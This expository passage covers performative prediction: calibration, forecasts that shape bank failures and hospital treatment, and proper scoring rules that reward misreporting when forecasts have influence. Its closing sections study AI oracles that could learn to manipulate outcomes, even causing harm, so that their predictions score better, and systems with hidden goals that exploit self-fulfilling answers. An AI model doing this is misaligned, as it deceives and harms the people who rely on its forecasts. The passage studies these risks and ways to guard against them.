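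Dawid's theorem also covers only what the forecaster expects, and she may be wrong. David Oakes objected in 1985 that every deterministic rule, meaning one that always gives the same forecast after the same history, is miscalibrated on some sequence. One such sequence has rain on exactly those days when the rule puts the chance of rain below 50 percent. It then always rains after a low forecast and never after a high one, so each forecast is at least 50 percentage points away from how often it rains on days with that forecast. The Bayesian forecaster gives this sequence a probability of zero.

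Real weather would have to be malicious to produce this sequence, but the regulator in version C produces the same one without malice, by reading the newspaper and rescuing the banks that seem in danger.

### What the adversary may see

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, found that a forecaster can avoid Oakes's objection by choosing her forecasts partly at random. With a suitable random method, she is almost sure to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

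Their 2011 survey gives a short proof from game theory. An adversary chooses the weather and wants to make the forecaster's calibration error large. If the adversary had to announce his method first, including the odds of any coin he planned to toss, the forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain, round it to the nearest percent, and be nearly calibrated. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of announcement makes no difference in such a game if both players may randomise. So some random method also keeps the forecaster nearly calibrated when she has to announce first.

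Foster and Hart show how such a method can work through what they call forecast-hedging, in which the forecaster makes today's error offset past errors on average. Suppose that when she said 40 percent, it rained on 30 more days than those forecasts implied, and that when she said 50 percent, it rained on 10 fewer. If she says 40 today, a dry day would help offset the past error, and if she says 50, a wet day would, but she doesn't know which is coming. So she says 40 with probability 1/4 and 50 with probability 3/4.

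We can measure her record by the sum of the squares of the two errors, which is now 900 + 100 = 1,000. On average, this sum rises by 1.78 if today is wet and by 1.73 if today is dry. If the permitted forecasts are spaced closely enough, the daily increases stay so small that her average error becomes negligible in the long run.

The two figures are nearly equal because the weather is the same whichever number she draws. If it rains when she draws 40 and stays dry when she draws 50, the sum rises by 16.8 on average. So the adversary may know her method, all past forecasts and outcomes, and the odds she is using today, but he must set the weather before he sees which number she has drawn. Foster and Hart compare this to a game in which a random strategy is optimal only if the opponent can't see the move it produces.

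Public forecasts violate this condition because depositors react to the number in the newspaper, not to the probability with which the forecaster chose it.

Foster and Hart deal with this by weakening the calibration requirement slightly. Ordinary calibration treats days with a forecast of 69.9 percent separately from days with 70 percent. Their continuous calibration pools nearby forecasts smoothly, and a deterministic method can guarantee it. The adversary can already work out such a method's forecast from the history, so seeing it gives him no advantage, and the guarantee holds even if the outcome depends on the forecast. Foster and Hart argue that decision-makers lose little from the weaker requirement, because someone whose forecast is close to the cutoff between her options is nearly indifferent between them.

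### Calibration when readers react

Perdomo applies methods of this kind to forecasts that shape their own outcomes. Each case, such as a bank, has features x that the forecast doesn't change. The forecaster reveals a probability p, and the outcome y can then depend on x and p in any way, even discontinuously, without the forecaster needing to know how.

The standard for her forecasts is multicalibration, which researchers on fairness introduced in 2018 so that forecasts would be calibrated within many groups of people as well as overall. Perdomo defines it by a list of tests. Each test c assigns a weight c(x, p) between −1 and 1 to every case, and the forecaster passes with error ε if

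|average of c(x, p)(y − p)| ≤ ε.

A test that gives every case a weight of 1 checks only whether the average forecast equals the overall frequency. A test that gives small banks a weight of 1 and large banks a weight of 0 checks the same thing among small banks. To check calibration at a particular value, a test can give weight only to cases with forecasts near that value.

For yes-or-no events, this is equivalent to a standard called outcome indistinguishability. In *From Fairness to Infinity*, Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2024) explain it by comparing the real outcomes with outcomes that a computer draws at random, using the probabilities the forecaster gave. She meets the standard if no test on a given list can tell the two apart. Perdomo observes that an influential forecaster who meets it may look as if she had no influence and simply predicted very well.

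Perdomo's method has two stages. In the first, the forecaster handles cases one at a time with an algorithm such as K29, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. For each probability p she might announce, K29 computes a score S(p). The score adds up her past errors (outcome minus forecast), weighted by how similar those cases and forecasts are to the current case and p. A positive score means the event has happened more often than she forecast in similar circumstances. If S(1) is positive or zero, she announces 1. Otherwise, if S(0) is negative or zero, she announces 0. If neither holds, the score changes sign between 0 and 1, so she searches for a p at which it is zero.

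This choice ensures that (y − p)S(p) is never positive, whether y is 0 or 1. A new error therefore never reinforces the old ones, and the total error on a test grows only like the square root of the number of cases. Because the inequality holds for both outcomes, the argument needs no assumption about readers, who may choose the outcome after seeing p.

In the second stage the forecaster stops learning. The algorithm has given her n forecasting rules, one for each past case. For each new case, she picks one of these rules at random and publishes its forecast. Perdomo proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of this combined predictor on every test in a list C is at most

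Regret(n)/n + 4√((log |C| + log(1/δ))/n).

Here |C| is the number of tests, and Regret(n) bounds the first-stage algorithm's total error on any test. For K29 and a finite list of suitable tests, Regret(n) is √(n|C|), so both terms shrink like n^(−1/2). With ten tests and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.14 after 10,000 cases and 0.014 after a million. No method has a faster rate in general, since even estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses has an error of order n^(−1/2).

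Unlike the first stage, the second restricts how the world reacts. The proof assumes that the combined predictor's error is the average of the errors the n rules would have if the forecaster used each one alone. This is right if readers react only to the published number. It could be wrong if they knew her method and reacted differently to a forecast of 0.3 depending on whether she randomises. The result therefore allows the outcome to depend on the published forecast but not on the forecaster's policy. It also excludes forecasts that change x, as when loan applicants rearrange their finances to get a better score.

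### Which tests can the forecaster pass?

Suppose a forecaster in version C publishes 0.49 for half the banks, chosen at random, and 0.51 for the rest. All the banks in the first group fail and all in the second survive. Her average forecast is 0.5 and half the banks fail, so her average error is zero. The table shows how she does on other tests and what happens if she moves the two numbers closer together.

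| Test | Error with 0.49 and 0.51 | Error with 0.499 and 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 for every case | 0 | 0 |
| Weight equal to the forecast p | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Weight falling in a straight line from 1 at p = 0.49 to −1 at p = 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Weight 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise −1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The last test separates the two groups no matter how close the numbers are. No forecaster can pass it in version C, because every forecast there is wrong by at least one half and the test gives all these errors the same sign, so they can't cancel.

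The first three tests are continuous in the forecast, so a small change in p changes the weight only a little. K29 covers any finite list of such tests. A test may still jump as the features x change, for example by counting only banks in one state. Perdomo shows that the list can include linear functions, low-degree polynomials, random forests and neural networks. Dwork and colleagues extend the method to tests that jump as p changes, but their extension randomises the forecast, which again requires that readers not react to the number drawn.

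Whether the missing tests matter depends on who uses the forecasts. Someone who treats 0.49 and 0.51 alike will find that about half of these banks fail, as the forecasts suggest. But a depositor who has noticed the pattern knows that a bank with a forecast of 0.49 is certain to fail. Foster and Hart's point that people near a cutoff are almost indifferent doesn't help, because the regulator's cutoff decides whether a bank survives.

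Calibration also harms the banks in version C. If the forecaster always published a 0.51 probability of failure, every bank would survive, but her forecasts would be 51 points too high. To bring her average error to zero with forecasts near one half, she has to let half of the banks fail.

### Calibrated and uninformative

Perdomo proves that a predictor that passes certain tests is also performatively stable, meaning that no rival on a given list would have had a lower squared error on the data the predictor's forecasts produce. The tests are p − 1/2 and, for each rival h, h(x) − 1/2. If the predictor passes them, its loss and each rival's loss on the real outcomes are close to what they would be on outcomes drawn from the predictor's own forecasts. No rival can have a lower loss on those simulated outcomes, because the predictor's forecasts are the probabilities that generated them.

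A stable predictor need not be optimal, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, and a construction in Perdomo's paper shows how far from optimal a calibrated forecaster can be. The true chance of the event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and one point below it otherwise. Every forecast is therefore wrong, but only by one point. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and a slightly higher number, 0.5 + α, the errors of the two forecasts cancel on average. Her error on a test c is 0.005 times the difference between c(0.5) and c(0.5 + α), which goes to zero as α does for any given continuous test.

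Her forecasts hardly vary, so they explain none of the variance in the outcomes. Her expected Brier score is about 0.25, and the worst score any constant forecast could get here is 0.2501. Always publishing 0, or always publishing 1, would have scored 0.01, so a forecaster could satisfy each of her auditors with an error 25 times larger than necessary.

(Perdomo's theorem is worded as if one mixture could pass all continuous tests to any desired precision. The proof supports a weaker claim, in which the choice of α depends on the test. For any fixed α, a steep enough continuous test gives an error of 0.01.)

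As in version A, forecasts of 0 and 1 are equally accurate but lead to opposite outcomes. A better measure of accuracy would therefore rule out the coin-tossing forecaster but would still not favour the better outcome.

### Accurate models that harm patients

Hospitals face a practical form of this problem when they use predictions to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. The centre predicts six-month survival from past records and treats only the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients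 it was helping.

In an invented example, the two groups are the same size. Among patients with slow-growing tumours, 70 percent survive for six months with or without treatment. Among those with fast-growing tumours, 50 percent survive with treatment and 30 percent without it. The centre used to treat everyone, so its model predicts 70 and 50 percent.

Evaluators usually check a model's discrimination, which is how well it separates patients who survive from those who don't. The common measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 once the centre starts using the model, because the patients with low predictions now do worse. The model appears to have improved even though survival in the fast-growing group has fallen by 20 percentage points.

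A change in AUC can be good or bad news, depending on whom the hospital treated before. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the possibilities for a model that uses one yes-or-no feature, in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one:

| How the hospital uses the model | Whom it treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats patients with the best predicted outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
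| Treats patients with the best predicted outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treats patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treats patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

For example, a hospital might start giving preventive drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. If the drugs work, fewer of these patients have heart attacks, and AUC falls. A hospital that looked only at AUC might then abandon a model that was saving lives.

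Calibration is a better check than discrimination in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 50 percent survival for a group in which only 30 percent now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues say that evaluators check calibration much less often. They also prove that staying calibrated doesn't show that a model is useful. If a model is calibrated both on the old records and after the hospital starts using it, then for each group of patients, either the treatment hasn't changed or changing it made no difference to their outcomes.

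The proof assumes that the model fits the old records perfectly, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) state in the preprint of the same title. The model's prediction for each group therefore equals the group's old survival rate. If the model is still calibrated, the prediction also equals the new survival rate. The two rates must then be the same, so any change of treatment had no effect on survival.

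With more features, a new policy might help some patients and harm others with the same prediction, and calibration would not reveal this. But average survival at each predicted value would be the same as before, as long as the mix of patients hasn't changed.

The theorem applies to a model that nobody has retrained. If the centre refits the model to its new records, the model will correctly predict 30 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours who go without radiotherapy. The model is then calibrated again, but these patients still don't get the treatment that would help them.

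*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar problem with ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. Suppose a hospital withholds ECMO from patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10 percent, and this rules out people who have had stem-cell transplants. Their survival may then get worse. If ECMO later improves enough to help them, the hospital won't be able to tell from its records. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, although this leaves a model with less data to learn from.

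The evidence that such harm occurs is theoretical so far. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used simulations, not patient data. In some simulations, AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse, even without extreme treatment effects. To find out whether a real model helps, they recommend a trial that gives it to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

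### Predicting the result of each decision

In all these examples, one number both describes the outcome and helps to determine it. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) separates the two roles by using a predictor that estimates the chance of the outcome under each possible decision. In the radiotherapy example, it would give patients with fast-growing tumours a 50 percent chance of survival with treatment and 30 percent without. Both figures stay right whichever option the doctor chooses.

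The user then decides what to aim for. Kim and Perdomo distinguish forecasting, which aims for a small gap between prediction and outcome, from steering, which aims for a good outcome. For example, if the user is choosing which number to publish about a bank in version C, the predictor would show that the bank fails after any number below 0.5 and survives otherwise. A user who wants a small squared error would publish 0.5, while one who wants the bank to survive could publish any number from 0.5 up. Both could use the same predictor without retraining it. A predictor that gives good decisions for a whole list of aims in this way is called a performative omnipredictor.

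A predictor can be useful for decisions even if the true probabilities are too complicated to learn. It only needs to estimate average loss accurately for each aim and each rival decision rule on a list, and for the rule it recommends. The recommended rule's estimated loss is no higher than any rival's, so its real loss can be at most slightly higher. Kim and Perdomo prove that predictors of manageable size can estimate losses this accurately however complicated the true probabilities are.

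These tests are more demanding than ordinary calibration. One of Kim and Perdomo's examples has two types of person and two possible decisions, one suited to each type. Suppose a good outcome has an 80 percent chance with the suitable decision and a 20 percent chance with the other. If someone makes the decisions at random and fits a standard logistic regression, without a term for the combination of type and decision, the model will predict 50 percent for everyone. It is perfectly calibrated on these random data, for each type and for each decision, but it is useless for choosing a decision. It would also fail a test of the rule "give each type the suitable decision", because 80 percent of people do well under that rule.

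Kim and Perdomo's method for learning an omnipredictor requires data from a trial that assigns decisions at random. With one such trial, they don't have to deploy every possible rule separately. Random assignment is reasonable for many school programmes or medical treatments, but a newspaper could hardly print random failure probabilities for real banks. The method also assumes that the set of possible decisions is limited and that decisions don't change people's features.

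Using a published probability to steer events also makes it unreliable as a forecast. If the forecaster in version C publishes 0.9 to make sure the bank is rescued, its true chance of failure is zero, so her readers can no longer use her numbers as the traveller uses a calibrated weather forecast. She could avoid this by publishing an estimate for each possible decision and leaving the choice to the regulator, but only if readers don't react to those estimates in turn.

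### Judging a forecaster by her record

Calibration is weak evidence of skill even when forecasts have no influence. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a city where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100 and 0 percent and is always right, while another says 50 percent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, although their average Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. (The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term, which measures how much the outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. The two forecasters differ only in the second term.)

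Foster and Vohra explain that more elaborate tests have the same weakness. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that if a test ends after a finite number of days and reliably passes anyone who knows the true probabilities, then someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass it by randomising their forecasts suitably. Long records of good calibration, such as that of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, are therefore less impressive than they look. By June 2019 the site had given a 10 percent chance to 107,962 events, of which 9 percent had happened. Foster and Hart suggest only that calibration is too easy to achieve to be surprising, not that the site's forecasters were hedging in this way.

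Poor calibration is stronger evidence of bad forecasting when the forecasts don't influence the outcome. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that optimistic pundits gave a 65 percent chance to favourable scenarios that came true 15 percent of the time, and those pundits were plainly wrong. If a forecaster is influential, the same gap between forecasts and outcomes could mean that people heeded a warning and prevented what it predicted.

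Comparing forecasters can reveal knowledge that one forecaster's record can't. Foster and Vohra describe tests that identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities. In version C, the public forecaster who mixes 0.49 and 0.51 has a Brier score of 0.26. A private forecaster who reads her forecast in the newspaper and knows the regulator's rule can predict every failure and score zero. But if he published his own forecasts and the regulator acted on those instead, he would do no better than she does.

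## Do scoring rules still reward honest forecasts?

Even under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who knows how her readers will react may publish a number she knows to be wrong because it earns a better score. Proper rules are meant to prevent this. A rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. But the proof that a rule is proper assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

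### Where the proof holds the chance fixed

The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes two lines. If an event has chance q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p = q. Since lower scores are better, the forecaster should report q.

The proof holds the chance fixed when it says that the last term doesn't depend on p. That term is the variance of the outcome, which measures how hard the event is to predict. It is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.09 for an event with a 10 percent chance. If readers react, f(p) replaces q, and the expected score becomes

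(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

When a forecast influences the event it predicts, the forecaster can improve her score by being more accurate or by making the event easier to predict. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts have no such influence. John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

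In version A of the bank example, the only correct forecast, 0.5, gets the worst expected score, while in version B it gets the best. The table splits those scores into the two terms.

| Version | Forecast | True chance of failure | Squared error | Variance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, self-fulfilling | 0 or 1 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| A, self-fulfilling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
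| B, self-defeating | 0 or 1 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| B, self-defeating | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The results differ because the true chance reacts to the forecast in opposite directions. When the forecaster in A exaggerates, the true chance follows her forecast, so her error grows slowly while the variance falls. In B the true chance moves the other way, so each point of exaggeration puts her forecast another 1.8 points away from it.

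If the fixed point is not one half, an honest forecast is not the best report under either kind of reaction. Suppose the correct forecast is 30 percent at two banks, whose readers react equally strongly but in opposite directions. At the first bank, f(p) = 0.18 + 0.4p, and the forecaster's best report is zero, although the bank then fails 18 percent of the time. At the second, f(p) = 0.42 − 0.4p, and her best report is about 34 percent, when the true chance is 28 percent. Overstating the danger a little prompts the owners to add capital, which makes failure rarer and easier to predict. Her best report is therefore wrong by 18 percentage points at the first bank, where the reaction is self-fulfilling, and by about 6 at the second.

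### No proper rule is safe from influence

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that switching to another proper rule does not avoid the problem. For any strictly proper rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function whose only fixed point is that probability, but under which a different report earns a higher expected score. This is true even if the true chance always moves by less than the forecast does.

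To see why, suppose first that whatever the forecaster announces comes true, so f(p) = p. Every forecast is then honest, and she only chooses which one to make true. Let G(p) be her expected score when she reports p and the chance really is p, with higher scores now better. (For the Brier score with its sign reversed, G(p) = −p(1 − p).) Under a strictly proper rule, the graph of G curves upwards like a bowl, so from any forecast between 0 and 1 she can improve her score by moving towards at least one of the ends. Now suppose the reaction is very slightly weaker, so that only one forecast between 0 and 1 is exactly right. The more extreme forecast that scored better than this one is now slightly inaccurate, but it still scores better if the change is small enough.

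The same function gives the size of the distortion. If she reports p and the chance is q, her expected score under a proper rule is G(p) + G′(p)(q − p), which is the height at q of the line that touches the graph of G at p. Setting q = f(p) and the derivative to zero shows that her best report, unless it is 0 or 1, satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

The left side is the misreport. On the right, f′(p) is how strongly readers react to a small change in the forecast, and the remaining factor depends only on the scoring rule. For the Brier score, that factor is p − 0.5.

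So her best report is exactly right only if readers don't react to small changes in it or the graph of G is flat there, as it is at 0.5 for the Brier score. Version B meets the second condition by coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the chance that either condition holds is zero.

The equation also implies that if the slope of the reaction stays between −L and L, the misreport under the Brier score is at most L/2. The logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, lowers this limit to about 0.22L. Language models train on a version of this rule when they learn to predict text.

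Simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues reached the limit for the Brier score. With linear, self-fulfilling reactions, the worst misreport equals L/2 for slopes up to 0.5, where it is 25 percentage points. It shrinks again with steeper slopes because the truth follows the forecast so closely. They also drew 1,000 random linear reactions for forecasts over five outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished. The best report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. The error was only loosely related to the strength of the influence, with a correlation of 0.31, and depended more on the position of the fixed point. The reactions were invented, so these figures show how large the errors could be, not how large they are in practice.

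### Tuning the rule

One factor in the equation depends only on the rule, so a designer can try to make it small. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with exponential rules. If G(p) is e^(Kp)/K for some constant K, the factor is 1/K at every forecast. In version A, where the slope is 0.6, setting K = 60 reduces the misreport to one percentage point, with the forecaster publishing 52.5 percent when the true chance is 51.5 percent.

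The designer has to know a limit on how strongly people react, and the payments become impractical. With K = 60, misreporting by a given amount reduces the forecaster's expected payment about 22,000 times as much when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. It would be hard to pay a human expert this way, and an AI system trained on such a rule might learn to predict well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similar guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all reactions of a given strength.

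Tuning the scoring rule also does not guarantee a good outcome when several forecasts would come true. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the forecasts that would come true (the fixed points) are 10, 60 and 90 percent. Under the Brier score, the AI's best report is that a run is certain, which makes the actual chance of a run 94.6 percent. A sharply tuned exponential rule brings the report close to 90 percent, which is nearly honest but still disastrous for the bank. If the newspaper had applied the same rule to the chance of *no* run, the best report would have been close to a 10 percent chance of a run, so the wording of the question could determine whether the bank survives.

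### Paying for accuracy alone

The forecaster profits from influence because her score includes the variance. Boeken and colleagues therefore propose to pay her only for the other term, the squared error. The payer doesn't know the true chance, but she can estimate the error if the same forecast applies to several similar cases. Suppose that the forecaster publishes p for n banks and a fraction r of them fail. The estimate is

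(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The subtraction removes the part of the gap that chance alone would produce. In version A, suppose she says zero for 100 banks and 20 fail. The estimate is 0.04 − 0.0016, or about 0.038. It would average exactly 0.04, while the estimate for a forecast of 0.5 would average zero, so honesty is now best.

This works with as few as two banks, because the incentive depends only on the average of the estimate. But the outcomes of at least two banks must be independent given the forecast, and nobody could have repeated the summer of 2008 for IndyMac to get a second outcome. A correct forecast must also exist, which rules out version C. If several forecasts are correct, as in the newspaper example, they all earn the same, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer or avoid the run.

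Alan Chan, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit that is more likely to catch larger misreports. Adding a fine to a proper scoring rule does not make honesty the best strategy, however large the fine. Near the truth, the chance of a fine rises with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain from influence rises in proportion to the exaggeration itself, so the gain is larger when the exaggeration is small enough. Suppose readers react as strongly as in version A, but the initial chance of failure is 60 percent. If the chance of a fine is the squared misreport, and the fine is five times the worst possible Brier score, the forecaster's best report is 61.25 percent. A larger fine moves the best report closer to 60 percent without reaching it.

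Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed salary and keeping the audit. The forecaster then gains nothing from her influence and can only lose by misreporting. This suits human experts better than AI systems, since it is unclear how to fine a program. The auditor must also be able to recognise the right answer, which may be difficult because a wrong forecast can look just as plausible.

Chan treats the honest report as the chance before anyone publishes a forecast. In version A this equals the fixed point. In version B it is 90 percent if the owners do nothing when no forecast is published. A forecaster who published that figure would pass the audit, but the true chance would then fall to 18 percent.

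### Forecasts for each decision

Much of a forecast's influence comes through the decisions it prompts. Like Kim and Perdomo, Boeken and colleagues therefore suggest making a separate forecast for each possible decision. In version C, the forecaster would say that the bank is certain to fail without a rescue and certain to survive with one.

This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the variables it conditions on. Boeken and colleagues prove that someone who knows only which variables affect which cannot be sure that a correct forecast exists unless this condition holds. If depositors read the forecasts and withdraw their money, the forecaster would have to condition on the withdrawals as well as the rescue, and on anything else that the forecast might change.

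Conditioning ensures that a right answer exists, but it doesn't ensure that the forecaster has a reason to give it. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example by Othman and Sandholm. In banking terms, suppose that a regulator must choose between two rescue plans. Plan X has a 50 percent chance of saving the bank and plan Y has a 25 percent chance. She picks the plan with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, she chooses X, and his expected Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. If he forecasts Y correctly but says that X has only a 20 percent chance, she chooses Y, and his expected score improves to 0.19. Nobody can test his false forecast for X because she doesn't carry out that plan.

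If the regulator can react to forecasts in any way, the forecaster may gain by lying about the plan that she uses. Suppose that Y would succeed 90 percent of the time, but the regulator uses it only if the forecast for it is exactly 80 percent. If he is honest, she chooses X, and his expected score is 0.25. Saying 80 percent for Y improves his expected score to 0.10, because Y is easier to predict and this outweighs the ten-point error. Such a regulator is odd, but a scoring rule would have to handle her to reward honesty however decisions respond to forecasts. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't reward honesty in all such cases.

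They also give a remedy for a regulator who always takes the action with the best forecast. She can pay the forecaster according to her own utility, for example 1 if the bank survives and 0 if it doesn't. He then wants her to choose X. This payment alone doesn't make him report the true odds, since forecasts of 90 and 10 percent would lead to the same choice as 50 and 25. But she can add a small bonus for accuracy, such as 0.2 × (1 − Brier score). Honesty then earns him 0.65 on average, while steering her to Y earns at most 0.41. The bonus must be small enough that he never gains by recommending a worse plan, so she needs to know roughly how much the plans differ in value. She also needs to be able to specify her utility.

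That last requirement is a problem for AI alignment, where much of the difficulty is specifying what people want. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) avoids the requirement by making two forecasters compete, with each receiving their own score minus the other's. If the regulator's choice makes the outcome easier to predict, both scores improve by the same amount and the difference doesn't change.

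Suppose both forecasters tell the regulator that plan X has a 20 percent chance of working, so she picks Y and each earns zero. If one of them switches to the true figure, 50 percent, the regulator chooses X, because she believes the more favourable forecast for each plan. The honest forecaster then beats the other by 0.09. Overselling also fails: if one forecaster says that Y has a 90 percent chance of working, the regulator chooses Y, and a rival who gave the true figure wins by 0.42.

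Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action she would most prefer if she knew the truth, and all forecasts about that action are honest. An equilibrium is a set of reports that no forecaster could improve on alone. Among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this result. Hudson infers that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so a developer who wants them must build them in.

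Under the main theorem, forecasters have no reason to lie about actions that nobody takes, but only a weak reason to be accurate about them. A decision-maker who wants accurate forecasts for those actions can sometimes choose them at random. With two or more forecasters, she can limit this to actions she would be willing to take. Chen and colleagues' earlier scheme for a single forecaster required some chance of taking every action, including terrible ones.

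Hudson's proofs require that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and that the list of actions is detailed enough. In one of Hudson's examples, a professor asks which restaurant to visit but not what to order. A forecaster could still influence the meal, perhaps by predicting that she won't enjoy it, which leads her to order something cheap. A search that repeatedly halves the list can handle a very large number of actions.

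Hudson also tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training rewarded models for their effect on the decision. Without competition, models' predictions for the chosen action were very accurate, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept rising. Competition between two differing predictions from one model also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and it worked faster than removing the reward for manipulation. The simulated worlds were small and used random probabilities, so the results show that the mechanism can work but not how well it would work with real forecasts.

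### Would a trained predictor exploit its influence?

Some researchers have proposed building oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, because they seem safer than systems that act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an oracle still affects the world through the people who use its answers. If it maximised its long-term accuracy, making the world more predictable might be a good strategy. In the newspaper example, that would mean announcing the run. In the extreme version of this worry, which Hudson repeats, the oracle would have a reason to cause deaths, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

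Whether training produces such a system depends on what it holds fixed. Most models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the forecast in the direction that lowers the loss. In version A, if the slope of the Brier score is calculated with the chance of failure fixed at its current value, it is 0.8(p − 0.5), and the forecast moves towards 0.5. If the calculation includes the forecast's influence on that chance, the slope is −0.4(p − 0.5), and the forecast moves away from 0.5 until it reaches 0 or 1.

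Ordinary training on past records uses the first calculation, because no forecast can change what has already happened. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study systems that deliberately block the second calculation. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, several such procedures lead to forecasts at or near a fixed point. If there are several fixed points, the one training reaches depends on where it starts, not on which has the best score. These results are a serious argument against expecting manipulation by default. Hudson's models learned to manipulate because the experiment included their influence in the gradient.

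But a developer can reward influence without putting it in the gradient. Suppose a company tries out several forecasters in version A, each on its own set of banks, and keeps the one with the best Brier score. The honest forecaster averages 0.25, while one that always predicts failure averages 0.20. The company keeps the second, although none of the forecasters was trying to affect anything. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and warns that a change in training can reveal it. In the paper's experiments, population-based training, which trains many models side by side and favours the better ones, could lead learners to act on the hidden incentive at high rates.

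Hudson describes other ways a model could come to take the effects of its own predictions into account. It might learn to search over possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score, including the effects of publishing it. A model trained only on historical data might also generalise to doing this once it is in use and knows that people read its forecasts. Neither possibility follows from the theorems about scoring rules, which assume a forecaster who already maximises her expected score.

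In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to formalize the case against manipulation. They propose a predictor whose training never rewards or selects it for the effects of its answers. Developers may not even choose between saved versions of the model by their accuracy after deployment, because that accuracy can depend on those effects. The predictor may still forecast what its own answers would cause.

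In their main theorem, Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss, before training favours any of them. The other is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a million and training could raise it a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a thousand. They argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that training will not favour those errors if the training signal does not depend on their consequences. They state both points as conditions of the theorem. Someone who expects capable models to learn to search for high-scoring predictions would dispute the second.

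The argument also doesn't cover harm that takes only one mistake, and a single published number could start a bank run. Bengio and colleagues handle self-fulfilling forecasts separately. The predictor estimates what would happen after each answer that the system might publish, in effect learning the reaction function. A separate program then looks for an answer that would be correct once published. If it finds several, it chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can audit. If it finds none, it can pick the answer with the smallest gap. In version C, that answer is 0.5, and the regulator rescues the bank.

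*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a way to test a model for this problem. Researchers tell the model they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask what experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They ask again, but say they will ignore the answer. If the model predicts simpler experiments only when researchers say they will follow its prediction, it may be choosing outcomes that are easy to predict.

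A simpler safeguard would be to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, since the person asking is about to read it. On this view, the danger is the freedom to choose between several answers that would all come true, rather than the answer's influence on events. A system with hidden goals could use that freedom to bring about an outcome that serves those goals.

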